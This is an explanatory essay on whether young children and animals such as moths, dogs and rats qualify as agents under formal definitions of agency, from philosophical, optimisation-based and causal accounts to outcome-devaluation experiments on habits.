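# Whether children and animals are agents under formal definitions of agency

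## What does it mean to call a child or an animal an agent?

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use the word, and some have tried to define it exactly, even mathematically. Under several of these definitions, an agent is a kind of optimiser. According to the glossary of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, the more agentic a being is, the better one can predict its actions from its goals, because it will do whatever gives it the best chance of reaching them. Young children and animals fit this description badly, although most people would readily call them agents.

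A two-year-old sets off across the kitchen for a biscuit tin, sees the cat, and chases it instead. A moth hears a bat coming and begins to tumble through the air at random. Both seem to be doing something, but neither looks much like an optimiser. An optimiser for biscuits would have carried on to the tin, and one for distance from bats would presumably fly straight away from the bat.

The child is invented, but real moths do fly erratically. Nakano and Mason (2018), in *Early erratic flight response of the lucerne moth*, hung 96 moths from fishing line and played them imitations of a bat's calls. The moths took evasive action in 22% of trials at the faintest level and 91% at the loudest. Some turned away from the loudspeaker. Others flew loops, zigzags and spirals, more often at the loudest level than at the faintest. Real toddlers wander, too. Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph (2018), in *It's the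 Journey, Not the Destination*, found that 15-month-olds walked as much in a room without toys as in a room full of them. How much of an infant's walking is aimless is still disputed. The longitudinal study *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors* found that infants directed their behaviour at particular targets more often as they learned to get about.

A goal is a state of affairs that behaviour is directed towards, such as having a biscuit in one's hand. Behaviour is goal-directed when the system produces or selects it because of the outcome it tends to bring about. Optimisation means pushing the world, or a choice, towards states that rank high by some standard. That standard is often a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. For example, the child's utility function might give 5 to catching the cat, 3 to a biscuit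 and 0 to standing still. Her change of course would then make sense, because the cat ranks above the biscuit and she had not seen the cat when she set out. There may, however, be no single set of numbers that fits her choices in general.

A policy is a rule that says how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. The moth's policy might be to usually turn away from a faint call, and to loop, zigzag or spiral with equal probability when the call is loud. A policy describes behaviour without mentioning goals, so a thermostat has one as much as a child does. Attributing a goal or a utility function to a system adds a claim about what its behaviour is for, and much of the argument over formal definitions is about when the behaviour justifies that claim.

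### Other things people mean by "agency"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, agency in the broadest sense is almost everywhere, because any two things that affect each other can count as acting on each other. Fire acts on a log in this sense. The encyclopedia's *Action* entry points out that ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a second sense, which does not apply to fire. The second sense is the relevant one here.

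Philosophers have often meant something much narrower by agency. On the standard theory, a being has agency if its beliefs, desires and intentions can cause its movements in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this looks too demanding for simpler creatures. Donald Davidson, whose work underlies the theory, thought that such mental states require language, which would exclude the moth and presumably any child who cannot yet talk. One way to keep the theory is to treat it as an account of intentional agency, one central kind, and to allow simpler kinds too.

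Agency is also distinct from moral responsibility. Nobody holds a two-year-old responsible for tormenting the cat as they would an adult. Steward (2022) argues in *Animal Agency* that although some animals follow social norms and seem moved by the suffering of others, it is implausible to hold them responsible for what they do. In her view, they can act but lack a kind of understanding.

Psychologists also study the "sense of agency", the feeling of being in control of one's actions. Moths may lack this feeling, but we don't need to know that to ask whether they act. Agency can also mean the freedom that other people allow. LessWrong says that a child with no freedom to act as she chooses lacks agency for external reasons, while a rock lacks it for internal ones. Only the internal reasons count for the definitions discussed here. A toddler strapped into a high chair and reaching for the biscuit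 tin has very little freedom, but she is clearly trying to get something.

### Four conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that most definitions of an agent rely on words, such as "action" and "goal", that also need defining. They started from what they hoped was an uncontroversial description of an agent as a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. From this they drew three conditions for agency. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, present them as four by separating having goals from adjusting behaviour to them.

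An agent must have a boundary that it maintains itself, without needing an observer to decide that its parts belong together, as someone might decide that a desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace". A living cell meets this condition because it builds and repairs its own membrane, but a gas in a container doesn't, because the container holds it together from outside.

An agent must also be the source of its own activity. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker requirement, that an agent at certain times changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. The test cannot be energy use, since a gliding bird spends hardly any energy, or the path of the movement, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it travel in much the same way. In their model, two symmetric equations describe how the state of the system, S, and the state of the environment,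 E, each change under the influence of both. A third equation, Δp = H(S), breaks the symmetry because, for a limited time, the system's state alters p, some of the conditions that govern the exchange. The diver's muscles do this at the edge of the cliff, before the diver falls.

A kitten fails this condition while its mother is warming it, even though it needs the warmth. Likewise, a toddler whose father carries her to the biscuit tin is not the agent of that journey. The definition applies to one interaction at a time, so the same kitten may pass when it stalks a leaf.

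An agent must also have goals or norms, which Barandiaran and colleagues treat as the same thing in simple cases. A norm is something that a system can fail to meet, as when a bacterium fails to find food. The laws of nature are not norms for planets, because planets cannot fail to obey them. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they are not governed by a norm. The norm must also come from the system itself, and for a living thing it comes first from what the thing needs to continue existing.

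The remaining condition is that the system adjusts its behaviour to its goals. In the original definition, an adjustment is adaptive if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system. A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition.

The moth meets these standards fairly well. Its tumbling is as disorderly as a tremor, but it begins when the bat calls, and the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* notes that unpredictable movement can improve an animal's chances of survival. The toddler is harder to classify. Eating biscuits helps keep her alive, but chasing the cat has no obvious survival benefit. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms that belong to psychological or cultural life, and they count habits among the processes that can sustain themselves. Her play probably qualifies on those terms, but they make the condition much vaguer than it was for the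 bacterium.

The four-part version is also looser about where the goal comes from. Abel and colleagues require a system to have a goal, but the goal does not have to originate in the system. Their running example is a thermostat, which would seem to fail under the original wording because whoever turns the dial chooses its set temperature.

Abel and colleagues argue that none of the four conditions yields a verdict until someone has chosen where to draw the boundary, which variables to treat as causes, which goals to take seriously, and which changes in behaviour to call adaptation. They call such a set of choices a frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees". A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. One could say that the moth adapts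 because a loud call changes its flight, or that it does not because it follows the same policy every time. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and no formal proof, and the choices may be less arbitrary than they suggest. But the examples show that a definition of agency has to specify which goals count.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) compares three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and what forces are acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation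 and what it has been exposed to, and then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, if a child likes biscuits and has seen which tin they are kept in, they would predict that she will go to the tin. In practice, nobody could make that prediction from a description of her muscles and nerves.

Dennett holds that the intentional strategy works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals, on birds, fish and insects, and even on clams. He is writing about belief, but Steward observes that agency could be understood in the same way, so that an agent would be anything it is useful to treat as one.

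With people and animals, the intentional stance often gives predictions that we could get in no other practical way. Dennett considers the objection that the stance would count everything as an agent, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He replies that we gain nothing from this prediction, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit.

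Dennett holds that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works once we adopt it is an objective fact. Martians with unlimited powers of calculation might predict every human movement from physics alone, and they would then have no more need to attribute beliefs to people than we have to attribute them to lecterns. Dennett argues that these Martians would still be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description that mentions beliefs and wants captures what those movements have in common.

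The stance also does not have to predict everything. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen sensible ones, and narrowing the field to those is already useful. Similarly, the stance predicts that the moth will try to get away, but not which loop it will fly. Dennett asks only that behaviour be "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way, and he does not specify how much prediction is enough. Whether a toddler whose wants change every half minute counts as an agent may depend heavily on that threshold.

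### Testing a definition against cases

A full definition of agency gives conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient, so all agents, and only agents, meet every condition. It can therefore fail in two ways. It can exclude a clear agent, as the standard theory does if it does not count a child who cannot talk. It can also include something that is clearly not an agent, as Dennett's definition would if he had no way to rule out a lectern.

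Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, shows how easily the second kind of trouble arises. He takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and proposes a mathematical test for being an entity. Roughly, every part of the thing must make every other part more probable. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also have this property, so the other conditions have to exclude them. He formally defines action and perception but leaves the pursuit of goals for later work.

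Steward uses animals as counterexamples, arguing that if a theory implies that they cannot act, we should question the theory. Her best case comes from Harry Frankfurt, who compared a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs a child is moving with strings. The legs may move identically, but only the first spider is moving them, just as raising your arm differs from having somebody else lift it. The counterexample is strong because we can see the difference between the spiders without knowing whether spiders have beliefs.

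Intuition is a less reliable guide for simpler organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent, whereas Steward doubts that even a paramecium, a larger single-celled organism, is one, since the temperature and acidity of the water might determine all its movements. A definition should not be accepted or rejected because of how it classifies such organisms. The toddler is a much safer test case. The moth falls somewhere in between, since a sceptic could call its tumbling a mere reflex.

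One can respond to even a clear counterexample to a definition of agency in several ways. One can amend the definition, as Barandiaran and colleagues expect to have to do with theirs. One can keep the definition and distrust the intuition, as the philosopher Don Ross does when he treats whole people as atypical agents. Or one can stop treating agency as a single thing, which fits the psychologist Michael Tomasello's distinction between several types.

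Formal definitions of agency set quite different conditions for a toddler or a moth to count as an agent. Some require the system to end up in the same few states from many starting points, despite disturbances. A causal definition requires that the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. Under a predictive definition, a system is an agent to the extent that assuming it has a goal improves predictions of its behaviour. Decision theorists require choices consistent enough to fit a single utility function. The most demanding definitions require an internal process that searches through possible plans and picks one by how well it serves a goal.

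## Does it suffice to reach the same end despite disturbance?

*The Ground of Optimization* (2020), an essay by Alex Flint, defines an optimising system as a physical system that moves from many starting states to a small set of end states, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint gives the example of his dog, which still finds its way to its water bowl when it wakes up if someone moves it a few inches while it sleeps. The essay only touches on agency, but the dog's reliable arrival at the bowl is a large part of what makes it look like an agent, which raises the question of whether an agent needs anything more.

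### How the definition works

Flint considers the whole scene, not just the animal. Here, the system is the dog, the bowl and the house, and its configuration space is all their possible arrangements. The target set is the small part of that space in which the dog is at its bowl. The basin of attraction is a much larger part, containing every arrangement from which the dog will get there. It includes arrangements where the dog starts on the rug, in the garden or behind a half-open door, but not those where it is dead or locked in a cupboard. If we put a chair in the dog's path while it is on its way and it still reaches the bowl, the system is robust to that disturbance.

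Many physical systems do not reach the same end after a disturbance. If you nudge one of several billiard balls moving around a table, they will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. If you nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes Flint's idea exact for a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set of surroundings C if, for every c in C, a grid that starts with p placed in c has property P at some later step. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. Requiring P only at some later step matters for animals, because a dog that reaches water drinks and then wanders off. If the definition required a system to stay at its target permanently, it would exclude the dog but still include a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley.

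Flint's wording leaves open whether the system must reach the target or only move towards it. A toddler in a high chair who strains towards a biscuit tin but never gets it fails the definition if she must reach the target. If getting closer is enough, we need a measure of closeness, which a target set alone does not provide. Flint also concedes that someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has a direction but no destination, and therefore no target set.

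Optimising systems differ on three scales. Robustness is the variety and size of disturbances the system can absorb. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on, like a robot and the vase it is moving. Retargetability is whether a tiny change could give the system a different target without making it worse at reaching its target.

### An infant reaching for a toy

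When an infant reaches for a toy, the target set contains the arrangements in which her hand is on the toy. The basin contains the positions of hand and toy from which she will succeed in reaching it, and this basin grows quickly in the first year. According to the review *The sticky mittens paradigm*, the first clear signs of goal-directed reaching usually appear between four and six months. Six-month-olds will even reach for a moving toy, starting before it comes within range.

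Some of the disturbances come from the infant's own arm. Corbetta, Thurman and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the feel of the arm with the sight of the object*, describe how reaching too fast creates forces at the joints that pull the hand off course. In studies that followed four infants week by week, the infants slowed the hand and steered it back while watching the toy. Other infants reached for glowing toys in a dark room, where they could not see their hands. They began to do so at about the same age as infants who practised in the light, so infants can reach a toy without seeing their hand.

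Experimenters can disturb older children's movements more precisely. In *Visual Online Control of Goal-Directed Aiming Movements in Children*, Mackrous and Proteau (2016) had 12 adults and 36 children aged 6 to 12 slide a cursor 150 mm to a target. In 15 of the 110 trials, the cursor jumped 20 mm to one side soon after it started moving. Every age group changed course during the first sweep of the hand, but none fully made up for the jump. When the cursor jumped right, the average correction was 6.5 mm, with no clear difference between age groups. When it jumped left, the two younger groups corrected by 6.8 mm, the 10- to 12-year-olds by 10.6 mm and the adults by 3.3 mm.

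By this measure, a six-year-old is more robust than an adult, though surely no more of an agent. Mackrous and Proteau also think the correction is automatic, because it happens even when people do not notice the jump. So a child's hand may stay on course partly through a mechanism that works without her knowing anything went wrong.

Newborns are harder to judge. Delafield-Butt, Freer and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective organization of neonatal arm movements*, recorded 480 arm movements by full-term newborns and found that 75% fitted a model of forward-looking control. The model's central quantity is τ = Y/Ẏ, where Y is the distance left to the end of the movement and Ẏ is the rate at which that distance is closing. A hand with 10 cm to go at 20 cm per second has a τ of half a second. Delafield-Butt and colleagues argue that a baby who regulates τ is guiding her arm to an end point, which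 would be an early foundation of agency. But they did not push the arms off course, and they took the end point to be wherever the movement stopped, so the result cannot show that a baby's hand would have reached the same place after a disturbance. The overview *Early influence of auditory stimuli on upper-limb movements in young human infants* finds no consensus on when intentional reaching begins.

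A newborn passes Flint's test in another way, because she tends to grow to adult size despite occasional missed feeds or weeks of illness. However, growing is not an action, and plants do it too.

### Balls, trees and thermostats

Flint imagines a tree in a sealed block of soil and air. The tree grows towards full size whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, and it can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down, so it counts as an optimising system. A ball in a valley also counts, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way. A galaxy with a big black hole in the middle that pulls in the matter around it counts too. Flint accepted the black hole example when a reader suggested it, and took it as a sign that the definition was not yet a good definition of agency.

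In Flint's view, the tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, apparently because no part of it does the optimising while another part is optimised. The DNA is a poor candidate for the optimising part, because every cell has a copy and a copy does nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection shaped the tree's ancestors but does not drive this tree's growth. But low duality, meaning the lack of a clear split between what optimises and what is optimised, is a weak reason to deny agency. Flint later agreed with a critic that duality is not a good test for artificial intelligence, since an AI could be robust to damage to its own parts. It does not seem a good test for animals either, since a dog licking its wound is acting on its own body.

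John Wentworth, writing on LessWrong, defines agency in its most basic form as taking different actions depending on what one observes, so as to achieve a consistent outcome. This seems to exclude the ball, which cannot observe anything and rolls where gravity pulls it. Infants meet the definition. In *Infant manual performance during reaching and grasping for objects moving in depth*, 10-month-olds watched a toy approach down a sloping board. They reached more with the right hand when the toy started on the right, and mostly with the left when it started on the left. The 8-month-olds tended to use the right hand wherever the toy started, but presumably they still aimed at it.

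A bacterium passes too, because it keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated and otherwise tumbles to face a new direction. A tree that grows branches towards the light arguably does as well. Wentworth's first example is a thermostat, which senses the temperature and heats or cools the room to roughly the same temperature each time. For Wentworth this is only the bottom layer of agency, and more capable agents add components such as world models and search. But if an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, even the bottom layer should exclude the thermostat, because most people would say that the goal belongs to whoever set the dial.

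Flint's scales do not separate the thermostat from the animals either. The table rates five systems on these scales. The ratings for the ball and the tree follow Flint, and the other three extend his reasoning.

| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Low: it recovers from a push but cannot get past a barrier | Low | Low: no tiny change sends it elsewhere |
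| Tree | High: it can regrow from a stump | Low | Intermediate: new leaf shapes would require new DNA in every cell |
| Thermostat and room | Moderate: it copes with an open window but not a cut wire | High | High: someone turns the dial |
| Dog and water bowl | High: it walks around obstacles | High | High: it smells food |
| Infant and toy | Moderate: she corrects her reach but cannot follow a toy that rolls away | High | High: someone shows her another toy |

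*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* raises the possibility that being easy to retarget makes a system less robust, because something in the surroundings may switch it to a new target. For example, a cat may divert a toddler who has set off for the biscuit tin, whereas nothing in the valley could divert the ball from the bottom. Flint suspects that easy retargeting is a sign of something like an agent. If so, a definition based mainly on robustness will tend to underrate toddlers as agents.

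### Bottle caps and livers

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan 2018) criticises a definition on which a system optimises something if that thing reaches a much higher value than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Under this definition, the cap on a water bottle would be optimising for water to stay in the bottle, because without the cap the water would probably spill or evaporate. Filan's liver would also be optimising Filan's bank balance, because Filan could not earn money without a liver.

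Flint excludes the bottle cap because its basin is no larger than its target set. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the system never moves from a wide range of states to a narrow one. If a water molecule got out, the cap would not bring it back. This answer depends on which starting states one counts, but it does capture a difference between a cap and a dog, which goes back to its bowl if it is moved away.

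Flint treats the liver differently, saying that the optimising system is the whole person together with the economy, and that asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This makes it hard to use Flint's definition to decide whether a child is an agent. A hungry newborn, her mother and their home reliably reach a state in which the baby has been fed, wherever the mother was when the crying started. The household is therefore an optimising system under the definition, but that doesn't settle whether the baby is an agent or only her mother is.

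Asking whether adding the baby to a scene turns it into an optimising system does not single her out, because an accounting program passes the same test. Adding the program to an office with an accountant produces a system that reliably arrives at correct accounts.

Comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened can also exclude real optimisers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, using a type of thought experiment named after Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a toddler takes a biscuit from a plate, and her father would have handed her one if she had sat still or waved her arms about. Her reaching did not improve the outcome, since she would have ended up with a biscuit anyway, but she was plainly reaching for it.

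### Measuring optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target the system has hit. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and n of them are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

OP = −log₂(n/N).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the formula with the second best of eight outcomes. Suppose an infant has eight toys within reach and picks up her second favourite. Two of the eight toys are at least as good as that one, so n/N is 2/8, or 1/4, and she scores 2 bits. She would have scored 3 bits for her favourite and 0 for her least favourite.

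If we divide a valley into 1,024 equal patches and suppose that the ball "prefers" lower ones, it scores 10 bits when it comes to rest in the lowest patch, far more than the infant. The score depends heavily on how many outcomes we count, so finer patches would raise it even though rolling downhill would be no harder.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests replacing n/N with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for example if the system took no action. The ball would have reached the bottom anyway, so it now scores zero. The infant still scores 2 bits if there was a one in four chance of an outcome at least as good without her acting, such as the toy landing in her hand. But this measure requires choosing a default, which a commenter on the article argues is most of the problem. It's fairly clear what doing nothing means for an infant, but much less clear for a ball.

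Yudkowsky has another way to exclude the ball. He argues that we should treat something as an optimiser only if doing so shortens our description of what happens and no mechanical description does better. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't shorten the description. Describing something as an optimiser is useful when we cannot predict the intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final outcome. For example, we may not know which way the dog will go around the chair, but we know it will end up at the bowl.

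Yudkowsky acknowledges that this makes whether something counts as an optimiser depend on what the observer knows. A powerful enough mind, like Dennett's Martians, would not need to treat even people as optimisers. Filan is uncomfortable with this criterion, because a program that searches for good solutions is still an optimiser after someone has read its code. Likewise, an infant would presumably still be an agent if neuroscientists learned to predict every movement of her arm.

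The research group Dovetail accepts that a ball in a valley optimises, and treats agents as a special kind of optimiser. Its page *Defining optimization* notes that even optimisation has no generally accepted formal definition yet. Dovetail says agents differ from the ball because they are "trying" to bring about the changes they make. That seems right, but a definition of agency has to explain what trying is.

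### Adding the ability to learn

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Flint's essay, objects that its definition describes what mathematicians already call an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends to move. She argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system that is still in the attractor's basin after a disturbance must still be heading for the target. She also objects that the definition leaves out learning. For Kosoy, agency is optimisation plus learning, so an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, a pandemic or runaway global warming would count as an agent.

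This distinguishes the thermostat from a child or a dog. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it cools the room when it should heat it, will keep making a cold room colder. If a plumber swaps the hot and cold taps, though, a child will soon work out which is which. A dog whose owners move house may look for its bowl in the wrong corner at first, but it finds the new place and remembers it.

A newborn can bring about very little on her first day, so she fails the test if only her present abilities count. But Corbetta and colleagues describe how infants learn to reach by trying a wide range of movements, some fast and some slow, and increasingly repeating those that worked. Delafield-Butt and colleagues note that by three months, infants can learn a particular kicking pattern that sets a mobile moving, a task evolution can hardly have prepared them for. If an agent is allowed time to learn,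 the newborn has a strong claim, perhaps stronger than that of many adult animals. Allowing this time seems closer to Kosoy's idea, because a learner in an unknown world is bound to make mistakes at first.

An insect with a fixed repertoire fares worse. Suppose the lucerne moth never learns, so its ways of dodging are fixed. It can dodge bats that come from many directions, but only because its ancestors lived among bats. Nakano and Mason's tethered moths took evasive action even though there was no bat and they could not fly away. Kosoy's definition would probably exclude such a moth, unless attacks from different directions count as different worlds. That seems too strict for an animal that responds to danger by trying to escape.

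The definition also needs to specify in which worlds a system must succeed. A fish on a riverbank thrashes about but usually fails to get back to the water. It is outside its basin of attraction, so it fails Flint's test there, and it fails Kosoy's if riverbanks are among the worlds in which it must succeed. No animal, including humans, succeeds everywhere. We could restrict the test to places where the animal normally lives, but then a fixed repertoire of behaviors may be enough to pass, and learning would do little to distinguish agents from other systems. The fish also seems to be trying to get back to the water whether or not it succeeds.

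## Do children and animals change what they do when its consequences change?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Similarly, one way to check whether a stranded fish is trying to reach the water is to ask whether it would behave differently if thrashing had a different effect.

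For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may stop the water as well as any plug, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

A toddler who takes a biscuit that her father would have handed her anyway also counts as an agent under the definition, because she would presumably learn to sit still if reaching always made him move the plate away.

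### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

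A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can land on the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is there instead:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

Choosing left gives only 0.3, so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that p = 0.25, because it will then probably slip to the right. If both change, it should go right.

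To turn this into a test, Kenton and colleagues use two layers of variables. Object-level variables describe the mouse's choice, position and utility on one trial. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, for utility it is where the cheese tends to be, and for the choice it is the mouse's policy.

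An experimenter who picks up the mouse once and puts it on the left intervenes on an object-level variable, and the mouse cannot prepare for it. Moving the cheese on every trial is an intervention on a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about. Once the mouse's behaviour has settled, the experimenter compares its new policy with the old one. If the policy has changed and nothing else differs except the cheese's location, that location affects the policy.

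The mouse might still be changing its policy for some other reason, such as being drawn to the smell. Another test is to make it land on a random side whatever it chooses. If it was choosing in order to get cheese, it should then stop responding to where the cheese tends to be. Similarly, if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice. That would show that it wanted to be in the right-hand square only to get the cheese.

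Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the option with the highest expected utility. No real mouse or toddler does this. Without those assumptions, the procedure can still detect a decision if the change in consequences matters enough to the animal, calls for different behaviour, and reaches the animal in a form it can respond to, but it may also find decisions where there are none.

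With this definition, unlike Flint's, we can tell which part of a system is the agent. In the household with the hungry newborn, we could change what crying achieves and see whether the baby cries differently, then change what the mother's arrival achieves and see whether she still comes. However, Kenton and colleagues found that their procedure wrongly identifies two agents as one when they share a utility function, as when a robot assistant's goal is whatever its user wants. It might also identify a mother and baby as one agent if both want the baby fed.

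### Putting a rat off its food

Animal psychologists were already running a similar test in 1981. Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived whatever the rats did. Then, away from the lever, they gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by making an animal ill after it eats. Back at the lever, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food. This comparison matters because illness alone might make any rat press less.

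This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson tested the rats in extinction, meaning the lever no longer delivered food. Otherwise, a rat could have pressed it, tasted the food and learned only then that pressing was no longer worth it. As *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) points out, any effect in extinction should reflect what the rat learned during training. The rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Other researchers have since found the same effect in monkeys and humans.

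Another test, contingency degradation, weakens the connection between the action and the outcome. The experimenter can do this by delivering food as often when the rat doesn't press the lever as when it does. *The three principles of action* describes a stronger version, in which pressing the lever stops the food. A goal-directed rat gives up pressing, while a rat acting out of habit continues.

Contingency degradation is closer than devaluation to the wording of the causal definition, because it changes what the action does. Devaluation changes what the food is worth but not the link between lever and food, rather like moving the cheese in the mouse example. The more important difference is how much time the animal gets to learn. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse play until it has finished learning, which would strictly take infinitely many trials. A rat in a devaluation test has to press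 less without ever having pressed the lever for food it dislikes, so it could easily fail the test and still meet the causal definition.

### Rats and people with habits

Adams and Dickinson's rats did not stop pressing completely, and the experimenters suspected that the remaining presses were habits, which are actions that a situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. In 1982, Adams rewarded some rats for 100 lever presses and others for 500 before devaluing the food. The rats with less training cut back, but the others did not, even though they would probably have left the food uneaten.

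Long training doesn't always have this effect. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats that could choose between actions earning different foods remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In another experiment, rats were trained for a long time on both a lever and a chain, in separate daily sessions. After they had their fill of the reward, they pulled the chain less but pressed the lever as much as before.

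If an animal had to pass a devaluation test to be an agent, these rats would be agents when they pull the chain but not when they press the lever. This distinction is reasonable for the rats' actions, though strange for the rats themselves. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* also classifies particular variables, so it could count chain-pulling as a decision and lever-pressing as a mere response. We would still have to decide how many decisions a rat must make to be an agent, and one seems enough.

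The evidence on people is much less clear. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that adults, too, became less sensitive to devaluation after long training. But Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, note that later studies have consistently failed to find that more training makes people more habitual. People often misunderstand the devaluation procedure. They may also form habits but have enough time in the test to override them.

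Hardwick and colleagues tested the second explanation by limiting how long people had to prepare a response. They trained people to respond to certain stimuli and then told them that some of the correct responses had changed. After more training, people made the old response more often, but only when they had very little time. Rafei and colleagues gave two groups the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in all, and then allowed them 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. One group had to hold back when the outcome had lost its value, and the other had to switch to a new response. The two tests gave different results, so they may measure different things.

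*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports inducing habits with a less artificial task. People opened an app several times a day to collect gold. On the third or tenth day, they got a message that their warehouse was full, which made any more gold worthless until the next day. The researchers then counted how often people kept opening the app.

Whatever the effect of training, people clearly do things out of habit. A man who drives towards his old office on the first morning of a new job is doing something that no longer serves his goal. He is clearly still an agent, although we might say that he was not exercising much agency at that moment.

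### Cartoons on a touch screen

In 2008, Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted the devaluation test for children between about 18 months and four years old. The children learned two actions with icons on a touch screen, and each action started clips from a different cartoon. The experimenters then played clips from one cartoon repeatedly. Small children soon tire of a repeated picture and prefer something newer, so this made that cartoon less attractive. Finally, the children could use both icons again, but neither started a clip.

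According to Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, children of all ages learned two actions that each produced a different cartoon, and came to prefer the cartoon they had seen less. But only those older than about 27 months favoured the action that used to produce it. The younger children apparently knew how to get each cartoon and were bored with one of them, but did not combine the two when choosing an action.

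The switched-off icons may have made the test harder. During training, a single response had always produced a clip, and many children stopped responding almost as soon as one didn't. In a later experiment with 42 children aged three and four, Klossek's group required a random number of touches, between one and five, for each clip, so that the children would be used to touching an icon without an immediate result.

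In that experiment, touching a red butterfly started clips from one cartoon and touching a green butterfly started clips from another, with the colours and sides varied between children. Half the children could choose between both butterflies on every trial, while the other half saw one at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips of each cartoon during training, which took around six minutes. The experimenters then showed three clips from one cartoon five times each, brought back both butterflies, and recorded the children's touches for a minute.

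Children who had been free to choose during training now favoured the butterfly that led to the fresher cartoon, while those who had seen one butterfly at a time touched both at similar rates. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), so this experiment alone is weak evidence. But Kosaki and Dickinson found the same pattern in rats. They gave two groups long training with the same two foods, and only the rats that could choose between two levers remained sensitive to devaluation.

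The children trained on one butterfly at a time touched the butterfly for the fresher cartoon 0.32 times per second, about as often as the other group (0.35), so they were probably not just confused by seeing two butterflies together.

One explanation is that these children had never seen what happened if they left a butterfly on the screen untouched, because they touched it every time and the cartoon always followed. The other children could see on each trial that touching red brought one cartoon and touching green brought the other, which may have helped them associate each action more strongly with its outcome.

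Another explanation is that the brain can choose actions in two ways. It can predict the particular outcome of each action, or it can rely on a running average of how rewarding each action has been, without any record of what the reward was. Using the average takes little computation, but updating it requires new experience. On this account, seeing one butterfly at a time made the task so simple that the average was good enough.

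Either way, the result makes it harder to use devaluation as a test of agency. Whether a child passed depended largely on how she had spent the previous six minutes, even though a typical child in this experiment was more than three and a half years old and could probably have asked for the other cartoon in words.

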